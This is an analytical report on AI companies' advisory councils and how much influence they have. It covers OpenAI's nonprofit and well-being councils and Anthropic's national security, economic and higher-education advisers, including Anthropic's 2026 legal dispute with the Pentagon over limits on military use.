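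Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reported that critics saw the commission from the start as "a transparent attempt to placate opposition". OpenAI chose the members, kept the disputed question of control outside their remit and set a schedule that fitted its own deadline for restructuring. California's charities and officials knew the members well, but a company that wanted good advice on philanthropy in its home state might sensibly choose the same people, so the membership alone proves little. The timing is more suspicious, because OpenAI needed Bonta's approval just then.

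The members showed independence by going beyond their remit to write about control and conflicts of interest, consulting organisations that were fighting the restructuring, and endorsing the state oversight that OpenAI had found inconvenient. Because their advice was published, OpenAI could not later give a selective account of it. Ross, who has since joined OpenAI's well-being council, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that there was an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company.

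The commissioners' independence caused OpenAI little difficulty, however. The company had conceded nonprofit control by July, so by endorsing it, the report supported the structure OpenAI was then asking the attorneys general to accept. The commissioners did not oppose the restructuring and assured the board they trusted its commitment to the mission. OpenAI would have found it much harder to praise a demand for separate boards or a fixed annual payout.

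OpenAI probably wanted the commission to help it win approval, and the members probably gave their honest views. These are compatible because visibly independent advisers give a company more credibility. Neither attorney general has said publicly that the commission affected their decision, so whether it helped is unknown.

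## Anthropic's council of former national security officials

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, six weeks after OpenAI's commission reported. The 11 founding members, mostly former senators, officials and congressional advisers, were asked to help Anthropic work with the American government and its allies. Six months later, the company was in open conflict with the Defense Department over how the military could use its models.

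### The founding members

Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reproduced the company's list of members, which included their other positions at the time.

| Member | Main former posts | Other positions in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the intelligence committee | Boards of Tenet Healthcare and the cyber company Nightwing; a senior role at HB Strategies |
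| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel; general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence | None listed |
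| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) under Trump | Chief executive of Wolverine Global |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson; senior director at the National Security Council | Executive at the telecoms company VEON; member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the NNSA under Biden; director of Sandia National Laboratories | None listed |
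| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer | Hoover Institution; Special Competitive Studies Project; member of the same U.S.-China commission |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency; executive director of U.S. Cyber Command | None listed |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary and deputy secretary of defense | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE |
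| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chair of the defense appropriations subcommittee | Fellow at the University of Chicago; analyst at MSNBC |

Anthropic's description of the group as bipartisan is fair. It included a former senator from each party, and Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby had each run the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, under presidents of different parties. Three members had served in the first Trump administration and none in the second, which had taken office seven months earlier.

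The members knew the government's needs well, but their experience was mostly similar, and none of their biographies mentions work for a civil liberties or humanitarian organisation. Fonzone, formerly the chief lawyer for the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, was probably the member best qualified to judge whether a surveillance programme was legal.

Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to expand the council as its partnerships with public institutions grew. It is unclear whether the membership has changed since the council launched.

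### How much of the remit was oversight?

The council's remit covered partnerships with government, industry standards for responsible national security applications, and government applications in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research.

The first two parts are about winning and serving customers. Luber, for example, could tell Anthropic which tasks take up most of a network defender's day, and Tester had overseen about $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. Such advice helps a company decide what to build and whom to approach.

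The council's work on standards comes closest to oversight, because standards can restrict what a model may do. Reuters described these as standards for security, ethics and compliance. The council was to help develop them for the industry, but its remit did not include checking whether Anthropic met them, reviewing contracts before Anthropic signed them, or judging whether particular military uses were acceptable. Standards also have commercial value, since a company that helps write the rules for government suppliers will probably find them easy to follow.

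Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. The timing supports this. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Anthropic's contract paid for two years of prototype work. The company had also offered its Claude AI models to the whole federal government for $1, a price that makes most sense if it expected agencies to pay more later.

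Anthropic was the first AI company approved to work on classified military networks, which gave it a lead to protect. Its partners there included Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became part of the Maven Smart System, which was built with Palantir and combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops.

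Anthropic also made models for national security work, called Claude Gov. According to Anthropic, they refuse less often when handling classified information and are better at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security. Analysts with the right clearance need a model that will read secret files, but a lower refusal rate can also remove a safeguard. Former officials could have useful opinions about which requests the models should still refuse. Claude Gov already existed when the council began, and there is no public evidence that members worked on it.

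Closer ties to government can also improve safety. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the NNSA to test a model in a top-secret environment and learn how such models might increase or help reduce nuclear risks. A company cannot easily run such tests alone, because the relevant knowledge is classified. Hruby's agency had therefore been working with Anthropic for more than a year before she became an adviser to the company, and more work of this kind would have fitted the council's remit.

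The council was also politically useful to Anthropic. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement answering claims that the company was out of step with the Trump administration. He cited its "advisory council that includes senior former Trump administration officials" as evidence that Anthropic worked with both parties. He did not mention any advice the council had given.

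### Members' other interests

Fontaine's membership of both the council and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most significant overlap. Anthropic announced his appointment to the trust before the council existed, and he kept that seat when he joined the council.

Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so Fontaine does not profit as a shareholder when it wins a contract, but his two roles could still conflict. As a trustee, he helps choose the directors who must balance profit against the company's public mission. He was also asked, as a council member, to help one part of the business grow, which may make it harder for him to be detached about that work. The overlap also has an advantage, because Fontaine could take other advisers' concerns about a military project to a body with power over the board, which members of most advisory councils cannot do.

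Shanahan was a director of Leidos, a large defense and technology contractor, and Blunt was a director of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company. Both companies sell to the government. Such companies might build products on Claude, recommend it to agencies or compete with Anthropic for contracts, and knowing Anthropic's plans early could help them in any of these cases.

Hodges and Kuiken both belonged to a commission that advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and this role overlapped with Anthropic's lobbying interests. In his October statement, Amodei argued against selling advanced American chips to China. The chips would strengthen Anthropic's competitors there and, in his view, the Chinese military. The two men may have agreed with him before they met him, but readers of the commission's advice on chips would have reason to care about their connection to the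 company.

Anthropic published these affiliations, which at least let outsiders look for conflicts of interest. The published account of the launch does not cover whether members are paid, when they must stay out of a discussion, how long they serve or how Anthropic can remove them. It also includes no commitment to publish their advice or respond to it. Private agreements may cover some of this, and there is no evidence that any member misused a position.

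### The dispute over military use

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. These customers could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The memo reopened negotiations over Anthropic's terms, according to the think tank AEI. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to accept that language and considering cutting off Anthropic, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

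The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on military use. Hegseth's terms let the military use Anthropic's model for anything the law allowed, while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses even if they were legal. The Pentagon's supporters worried that a supplier that set its own limits might interfere with operations. One person quoted by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire asked what would stop Anthropic from shutting off its model during a mission.

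Anthropic's defenders replied that its limits were ordinary. In an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, defense and AI leaders argued that Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was consistent with the laws of armed conflict and that its ban on mass surveillance was grounded in the Constitution. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI later told a court that current AI systems cannot reliably select and attack targets without human control.

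Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. AEI reports that if Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract, be labelled a risk to the military's supply chain, or be compelled to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a company statement, Amodei said Anthropic would strongly prefer to keep serving the department with both safeguards in place, and offered to help the department move smoothly to another supplier if necessary.

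Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, which AEI says no American company had received before. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth had implied that military suppliers would have to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

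Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts reached opposite results. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them.

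On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a supplier's open enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply chain risk.

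On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September decision. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, so Anthropic had won against one designation and lost against the other.

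### Where the council was during the dispute

The council was well equipped to help. Patrick Shanahan had run the Pentagon and knew how it buys technology, Tester had controlled much of its budget, and Fonzone knew intelligence law. The dispute also fell within the second part of the council's remit, because Anthropic was losing one of its most important government partnerships.

Even so, there is no public record of any member advising Anthropic on the dispute or mediating in it. Blunt, Tester, Fontaine, Kuiken and Shanahan do not appear to have commented on it publicly, though a remark by a less prominent member could have escaped notice. The Daily Wire reported that Anthropic's own national security team, including the former White House official Tarun Chhabra, took part in the negotiations. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described efforts by Anthropic's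 investors to limit the damage and a letter of concern from a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Many other former officials did speak. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a court brief in which nearly two dozen former senior military figures, including several past secretaries of the Navy and Air Force, argued that civilian leaders were misusing national security powers to punish a company. Gizmodo reported that former CIA director Michael Hayden signed an open letter against the designation. A second group of former national security officials supported Anthropic in the appeals court, and *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (Society for the Rule of Law, 2026) names eight of them. None of the signatories named in these accounts was a founding member of the council, but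 the accounts do not list everyone who signed.

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of Fontaine's think tank, called the designation contradictory because the military had used Anthropic's tools in its operations against Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026). Jack Shanahan, who spoke at the same event, is a retired general and not the council's Patrick Shanahan. Fontaine is not known to have commented.

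Members may have had good reasons to keep quiet. In Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, one investor said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. The company may have made the same request of its advisers, though nobody has reported this. Members who worked with military suppliers had a further reason for caution, because Hegseth was threatening to bar such companies from dealing with Anthropic at all. A public defense from a member also might not have persuaded many people, since members could less easily present themselves as independent than retired officers with no announced connection to the company.

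The council was publicly silent, but its members could have spoken privately to Amodei or to old colleagues at the Pentagon, and either conversation would probably have stayed secret. They might have urged Amodei to hold firm or to compromise. The failure of the negotiations is not much evidence that their advice was bad, because Hegseth was demanding something that Anthropic had decided not to give. Still, the council did not prevent a complete breakdown between Anthropic and the Pentagon within six months of its launch. Its members' contacts may have been less useful than they looked, since none of the members had served in the administration that was making the decisions.

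The council's remit was also poorly suited to the hardest part of the dispute. Anthropic had asked these advisers how to serve the military well, but it now had to decide which military uses to refuse, even if that meant losing the customer. Amodei could have consulted them about this, but the published remit did not require him to.

### OpenAI's appointment of Dan Driscoll

OpenAI sought similar expertise by hiring one person. On 2 November 2026 it announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. He would advise senior leaders and outside partners on the use of AI in national security and cybersecurity, especially among American allies. He would also help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need.

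These duties closely resemble the first two parts of the Anthropic council's remit. OpenAI's announcement mentions responsible use, as Anthropic's did, but does not give Driscoll a role in reviewing the company's contracts or deciding which uses to prohibit.

Driscoll had left the government two months earlier. As Army Secretary, he had pushed the Army to reduce bureaucracy for drone makers and to buy commercial software rather than commission its own, a policy that could benefit companies such as OpenAI. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thought his move to OpenAI could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. There is no evidence that Driscoll made any decision in government with this job in mind.

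Lee considered the appointment part of a trend. OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024, and later that year it partnered with the defense company Anduril to counter drones. It had also reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during Anthropic's dispute.

Driscoll had resigned after widely reported disagreements with Hegseth over promotions and the pace of modernization, so he was not an obvious choice for a company that simply wanted Hegseth's favour. He may be more useful to OpenAI in dealing with allied governments, which its announcement emphasised. As Army secretary, he had travelled around Europe to negotiate over the war in Ukraine.

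A single adviser inside OpenAI can probably give the company more time and learn more about its products than a council of busy outsiders could. But he brings only one person's experience and depends on OpenAI for his position, whereas most of Anthropic's advisers had other work and could have resigned in protest without losing much.

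## Anthropic's advisory groups of economists and educators

Before it announced its national security council, Anthropic formed an advisory council of economists in April 2025 and an advisory board of university leaders that August. Neither group is known to have published its own advice. More is known about the economists' influence, because Anthropic has credited several of them with particular policy ideas and one now works for the company.

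### The economists and their remit

Anthropic announced its Economic Advisory Council on 28 April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*. Verdict named the eight founding members, and Shapiro, in *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research*, described their posts:

- Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who also chairs the Mercatus Center, a research institute there.
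- Oeindrila Dube of the University of Chicago, a professor of global conflict studies.
- John Horton of the MIT Sloan School of Management, who studies labour markets and how AI affects them.
- Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who specialises in the economics of AI.
- John List of the University of Chicago.
- Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, a labour economist who worked for the Justice Department's antitrust division from 2022 to 2024.
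- Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers.
- Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics (LSE), a former member of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates.

Anthropic planned to add members as its research progressed. Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* that the council had 10 members by June 2025, but did not name the additional two.

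The council advises on how AI affects labour markets, economic growth and wider socioeconomic systems. Korinek told Hendrick that his role was to guide research and to comment on Anthropic's assessments of its economic impact, so that they "capture the full picture". Members can therefore say that Anthropic has underestimated a harm, which gives them more room to criticise than the national security advisers have. However, the remit covers research on AI's consequences but not decisions about which models to release or how to price them.

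Korinek took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher. It is not public whether the other members are paid, what their terms of office are, or how they can be removed. The council seems to have lasted until at least August 2026, when Ioana Marinescu's university profile at the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy still mentioned her membership.

### The Economic Index and the grants

Much of the council's work concerns the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public datasets that track the spread of AI across occupations and industries, based on records of how people use Claude. It also measures whether users work through a task with Claude or delegate the whole task. By October 2025 Anthropic had observed a shift towards delegation.

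Outside economists can help interpret such data, which is easy to misread. More delegation might mean that companies need fewer workers, or that people are handing over tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Claude's users are also unlikely to be typical of the workforce, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story".

The Index has changed since the council began. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, its fifth report, on usage in February 2026, built on a framework of "economic primitives" introduced in the fourth. There is no public evidence that the council suggested this change, though a council of economists might well do so. No data release is publicly credited to the council either.

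In June 2025 Anthropic added the Economic Futures Program, which offered outside researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical studies, plus $5,000 in Claude credits. Anthropic asked recipients to share their findings within six months. It also invited researchers to present policy proposals at events in Washington and London.

A year later the company moved to much larger projects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million, mostly in grants of $5 million to $30 million, and rules out direct grants below $1 million. Anthropic said it had found many small grants hard to manage and thought large trials would have more impact. The published terms of the two programmes give the council no role in choosing topics or recipients, though Anthropic may have consulted members informally.

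### What happened to the economists' policy ideas

The council's clearest public contribution is to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published on 14 October 2025, which sets out nine groups of policy ideas. Anthropic wrote that most of the ideas came from council members, participants in its events and independent researchers. The paper names four of the council's founding economists. Readers can trace their ideas further in Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, a set of recommendations to the American government published eight months later.

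| Member | Idea in October 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Faster permits, including for energy projects | Anthropic already supported this before October 2025 |
| Marinescu | "AI insurance" for people who lose jobs to AI | The framework recommends similar help for displaced workers if unemployment reaches about 10 percent, without crediting her |
| Korinek | Taxes on AI output, robots and digital services | The framework lists taxes on AI use as a possible source of revenue but does not yet recommend them |
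| Horton | A value-added tax | The framework lists broad consumption taxes on the same terms |

Korinek's idea is the best test of the council's influence, because it could cost Anthropic money. He and Lee Lockwood, also at the University of Virginia, argue that governments, which rely heavily on taxing work, will need another source of revenue if AI replaces much of it. While people still do most of the consuming, governments could tax the tokens, or small units of text, that people buy from AI companies. If AI systems later consumed much of the economy's output, a tax on human customers would miss that consumption, and a tax on computing hardware might work better. A hardware tax would distort investment, so they see it as more suitable for that later stage.

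Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit, but added that the ideas in the document were not necessarily its own positions. By September 2026 its chief economist, Peter McCrory, was speaking more warmly about the idea. 赵 reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* that McCrory, at a Harvard event, compared a token tax to a carbon or tobacco tax, as a way to discourage companies from adopting too much AI.

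This progression is weaker evidence of the council's influence because Korinek did not remain an outsider. In March 2026 he joined the economics team of the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to study AI's effects on society, according to *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (Waters, 2026). He took leave from his university to do so. It is not public whether he kept his council seat.

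The June framework cites three papers that Korinek co-wrote, including one with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Anthropic uses the paper with Stiglitz to argue that governments should steer or stagger the introduction of a very disruptive technology if they cannot compensate the losers well. Anthropic then says that if unemployment reached around 10 percent, it would support rules and incentives to slow worker displacement, provided they applied to every company. But the framework does not mention the council, and Anthropic could have learned of the argument from the published paper or from Korinek as an employee.

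The economists contributed to the October document that Anthropic published, but there is no proof that their advice as council members changed the company's policy.

Like Nat Friedman at Meta, Korinek went from adviser to employee. Joining the staff has probably given him more influence over Anthropic's research. He had earlier refused the company's money to stay independent, but he now depends on it for a job.

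### A more open kind of review

Anthropic has also consulted economists outside the council and described that process in more detail. In September 2026 it published a model of how AI might affect American growth, wages and unemployment by 2030, with Korinek among the authors. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* names 18 outside economists who commented on a draft of the technical report, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. None of the council's eight founding members is on the list.

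Several reviewers pointed out that AI might raise the returns to capital, giving capital owners more of the gains. Several also noted that wages in the occupations most affected by AI might diverge from wages elsewhere. Anthropic added both effects to the model. In the published version's most extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from about 60 percent to 45 percent, and knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10 percent.

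Anthropic also described objections it had not resolved. The model does not follow individual workers, so it shows only roughly what losing a job costs them. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and others thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Anthropic had no duty to respond to these reviewers, and it chose which of their comments to report. Even so, readers can see who gave advice, what the company changed and which criticisms remain. Anthropic could publish the same information about its council without revealing commercial secrets, since the council also advises on research intended for the public.

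### The board of university leaders

Anthropic (2025) announced its Higher Education Advisory Board on 21 August 2025. The chair is Rick Levin, who was president of Yale for 20 years and then chief executive of the online course company Coursera. The other members are:

- David Leebron, a former president of Rice University.
- James DeVaney, who leads academic innovation at the University of Michigan.
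- Julie Schell, who oversees academic technology at the University of Texas at Austin.
- Matthew Rascoff, who runs digital education at Stanford.
- Yolanda Watson Spiva, president of Complete College America, a group that works to raise graduation rates.

Anthropic asked the board to help guide how Claude serves teaching, learning and research. Levin said, "Our role is to advise the company", on policies as well as products, and mentioned academic integrity and student privacy. Anthropic wrote that the board "will ensure AI strengthens rather than undermines learning", but the board cannot ensure this because it has no binding authority.

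The board's members know how universities choose technology and what worries administrators. None is a student, and none joined primarily as a classroom teacher. Schell, however, is an expert in learning science and planned to bring the board feedback from students and staff at her university. Several members work for institutions that might buy Claude, so the board could also help Anthropic understand its customers. Anthropic's announcement does not cover pay, terms of office or conflicts of interest.

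Anthropic had already launched Claude for Education, a version of its chatbot for colleges, on 2 April 2025 (Fore, 2025). The first customers to offer it across their campuses included Northeastern University, Champlain College and LSE (Internet2, 2025). The board could therefore influence how the product developed, but it came too late to advise publicly on whether to launch it.

Schell told GovTech, in *Anthropic Taps Higher Education Leaders for Guidance on AI*, that she had helped vet existing tools such as Learning mode, a setting meant to encourage students to think critically. She did not describe any resulting changes. Anthropic has attributed the design of Learning mode to its own research into how people use Claude, without mentioning the board.

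Anthropic released three courses on using AI, two for teachers and one for students, under a licence that lets any institution adapt them. It said it developed them by "working with the advisory board and educators worldwide". But it released them on the day it announced the board, and two professors from outside the board, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, co-developed them. Board members may have commented on drafts beforehand, but their contribution is not public, so the courses are weak evidence that the board had an effect.

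Fitzpatrick (2025), in *Anthropic's Higher Ed AI Board Signals Shift From Tools To Guardrails*, saw a dual strategy in the announcement, with Anthropic influencing policy through academic leaders while offering practical tools to speed up adoption. These aims can conflict. A university might reasonably decide that first-year students should write their essays without AI, but the board's remit is to consider how Claude can serve teaching well, which presumes that Claude will have a place in it.

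The board had met once when Schell spoke to GovTech a few weeks after the announcement, and she expected it to meet regularly. The ASU+GSV Summit's biography of Rick Levin still listed him as chair in June 2026. Little else about the board's work is public.

### What the councils add to paid research

A research grant usually funds research on a question that someone has already chosen. A standing council can advise the company earlier, telling it that it is asking the wrong question or that its data cannot support the conclusion it wants to draw. Schell, for example, could explain why a feature that students like may not help them learn. Members can also compare proposals from different fields, which the author of a single study has little reason to do.

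These benefits are plausible, but they are harder for outsiders to check than a published study. Anthropic also had other ways to reach many of the same experts. It partnered with an economics institute at the University of Chicago, where Dube and List teach, and gave the institute's economists access to Claude. LSE, Tenreyro's university, hosted one of the policy events. There is no evidence that council membership influenced either arrangement.

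No member of either group is known to have publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the group's advice or resigned in protest. Academics may prefer to publish their criticisms in papers, and the economists have had little to object to because Anthropic has published ideas it does not necessarily endorse.

McCrory's work may provide a harder test. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He described this as part of an effort to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests. The economists are well qualified to advise on that choice, but it is not known whether Anthropic has asked them.

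### Changes in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have announced another advisory council in 2026, or to have closed either of these. It has brought economists into roles closer to its decisions. Besides hiring Korinek, it announced in July that former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke would join its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research, as the council does, but as a trustee he also helps appoint the company's directors.

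The founding economists were all academics or former officials, and none represented workers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the June framework, Anthropic promised to consult workers, unions and small business owners directly, because they know things about AI's effect on jobs "that no dataset tells us". It did not say whether they would have their own council.

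## OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI: members, remit and methods

OpenAI's well-being council advises on ChatGPT, which more than 900 million people were using each week by February 2026, whereas Anthropic's economists and educators mostly advise on research and on products for institutions. OpenAI introduced the council's members on 14 October 2025, seven weeks after a family sued the company over a teenager's suicide. It has since linked the council's advice to two safety features but does not appear to have published the advice.

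### The pressure on OpenAI in 2025

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a second case from the same month, in which a mother wrote in The New York Times that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. ChatGPT had not encouraged the woman to kill herself, but it had not alerted anyone, which a human therapist would have had to do.

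These cases called for different remedies, because parents can supervise a teenager's account but not an adult's. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan that covered both. OpenAI would send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which had followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests. The company would also make emergency services easier to reach and let people connect with a trusted contact.

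OpenAI planned to introduce parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as ChatGPT's memory, and receive an alert if the system detected that the child was in acute distress. Rules on how ChatGPT should respond to a teenager would apply by default.

The same post named the council, which OpenAI said it had begun convening earlier that year. Nine days later the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots at several companies, including OpenAI. The inquiry came too late to be the original reason for the council, though the headline of Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* could suggest that it was. The inquiry may still have hurried the formal launch.

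On 4 August 2025, about three weeks before the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it was convening an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. The lawsuit was therefore not the original cause either, though it may have affected how quickly OpenAI introduced the members. The company's later accounts of the council's origins differ slightly. In September it wrote as if the council already existed, but in October it said it had consulted many of the experts informally before looking for more people as it "formalized" the group.

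### The eight founding members

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named all eight.

| Member | Position | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research director of the Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer of the nonprofit everyone.AI | AI and child development |
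| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor at Georgia Tech | Computational research on online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor at Hunter College; co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics | Psychology; digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Psychiatry and digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Professor at Northwestern University | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety |
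| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Video games, social media and well-being |
| Robert Ross | Former head of the California Endowment | Paediatrics and public health |

OpenAI chose the council's members. According to Georgia Tech (2025), it invited De Choudhury because she knew how digital resources affect young people's mental health. Most of the others had also studied how people use technology, so they were well placed to notice, for example, that a feature meant to comfort lonely users might keep them from calling a friend.

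The council included no one chosen to speak for teenagers, parents or bereaved families. Dennis-Tiwary's company makes digital mental health products and could benefit from knowing OpenAI's plans early. OpenAI disclosed her role at the company, and there is no sign that she misused her position on the council.

Ross came from OpenAI's nonprofit commission, where his role was very different from advising staff on how a product behaves, as the well-being council does. OpenAI's announcement of the council describes his career in medicine and philanthropy but does not mention the commission.

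A company that reappoints its advisers may favour people who are easy to work with, but Ross has criticised OpenAI in the press and apparently still had his seat in June 2026. His experience on the commission could also help the council, because he heard from community groups whom academic researchers might not meet.

### What the council may advise on

In September, OpenAI said that the council would advise on the company's "product, research, and policy decisions". Members would help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design future safeguards. In October, OpenAI announced that this work would cover ChatGPT and Sora, its video app, for users of all ages.

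The definition of well-being could affect how OpenAI judges its products. If the company measured well-being by asking people whether they had enjoyed a conversation, someone who was becoming dependent on ChatGPT might rate it highly. A measure that included sleep, schoolwork and time with friends could produce a low score for the same person. If the council influenced the choice of measure, it would indirectly affect many later decisions. OpenAI has not publicly credited the council with any particular measure.

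After the first session in early October 2025, OpenAI planned regular check-ins and meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations and which guardrails would best support its users. OpenAI did not say how often the group would meet, whether it would vote or whether it could add its own subjects to the agenda. According to a New York Times passage reproduced in Georgia Tech's *Munmun De Choudhury Social and Computer Science Expert*, the council advises OpenAI's policy team. Members can therefore reach people who write rules for the product, but OpenAI has not announced that they have a right to address the board or the Safety and Security Committee.

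Some of the council's first discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might "empower" people in their daily lives. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the first meeting concentrated on how AI could benefit mental health, such as by helping people feel more connected to others. That was a surprisingly optimistic start for a company facing a lawsuit over a suicide. Still, a council that discussed only emergencies would neglect most of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI had promised further meetings on guardrails.

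OpenAI's statement that it remains responsible for its decisions also gives the members some protection, since the company cannot easily blame them if a safeguard fails. OpenAI did not promise to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

The council may no longer cover Sora, one of the two products named in its description. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that the head of Sora was leaving, weeks after OpenAI announced plans to discontinue support, apparently for Sora. In June, OpenAI's description of the council still included Sora.

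### Parental controls and Trusted Contact

When OpenAI launched the council, it said that members' feedback had shaped the tone of the alerts to parents so that the messages would "feel caring and respectful" to teenagers and their families. It described no other effect of the council at the time.

An alert that sounds like an accusation could lead a frightened parent to punish the child, and teenagers who expected that might stop telling anyone how they felt. A psychologist could help OpenAI avoid this with a few changes of wording, at almost no cost.

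OpenAI claimed less for the council than some reports did. It said that it had asked for help prioritising the controls and alerts, but the only result it described was the change in tone. It did not say which members it had asked, what order they had recommended or whether it had followed their recommendation. Digital Watch wrote that the council had already influenced how OpenAI prioritised these features. In September, OpenAI had asked the council to help design "future iterations" of the controls, which suggests that the first version was already well advanced.

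The most difficult decision about the alerts is probably when to send one. The system will miss some teenagers who need help if it alerts parents only to very clear signs of danger, but if it alerts them to every sad remark, they may learn to ignore the alerts, and some children will lose their privacy for no benefit. OpenAI has not said whether council members advised on where to set this threshold.

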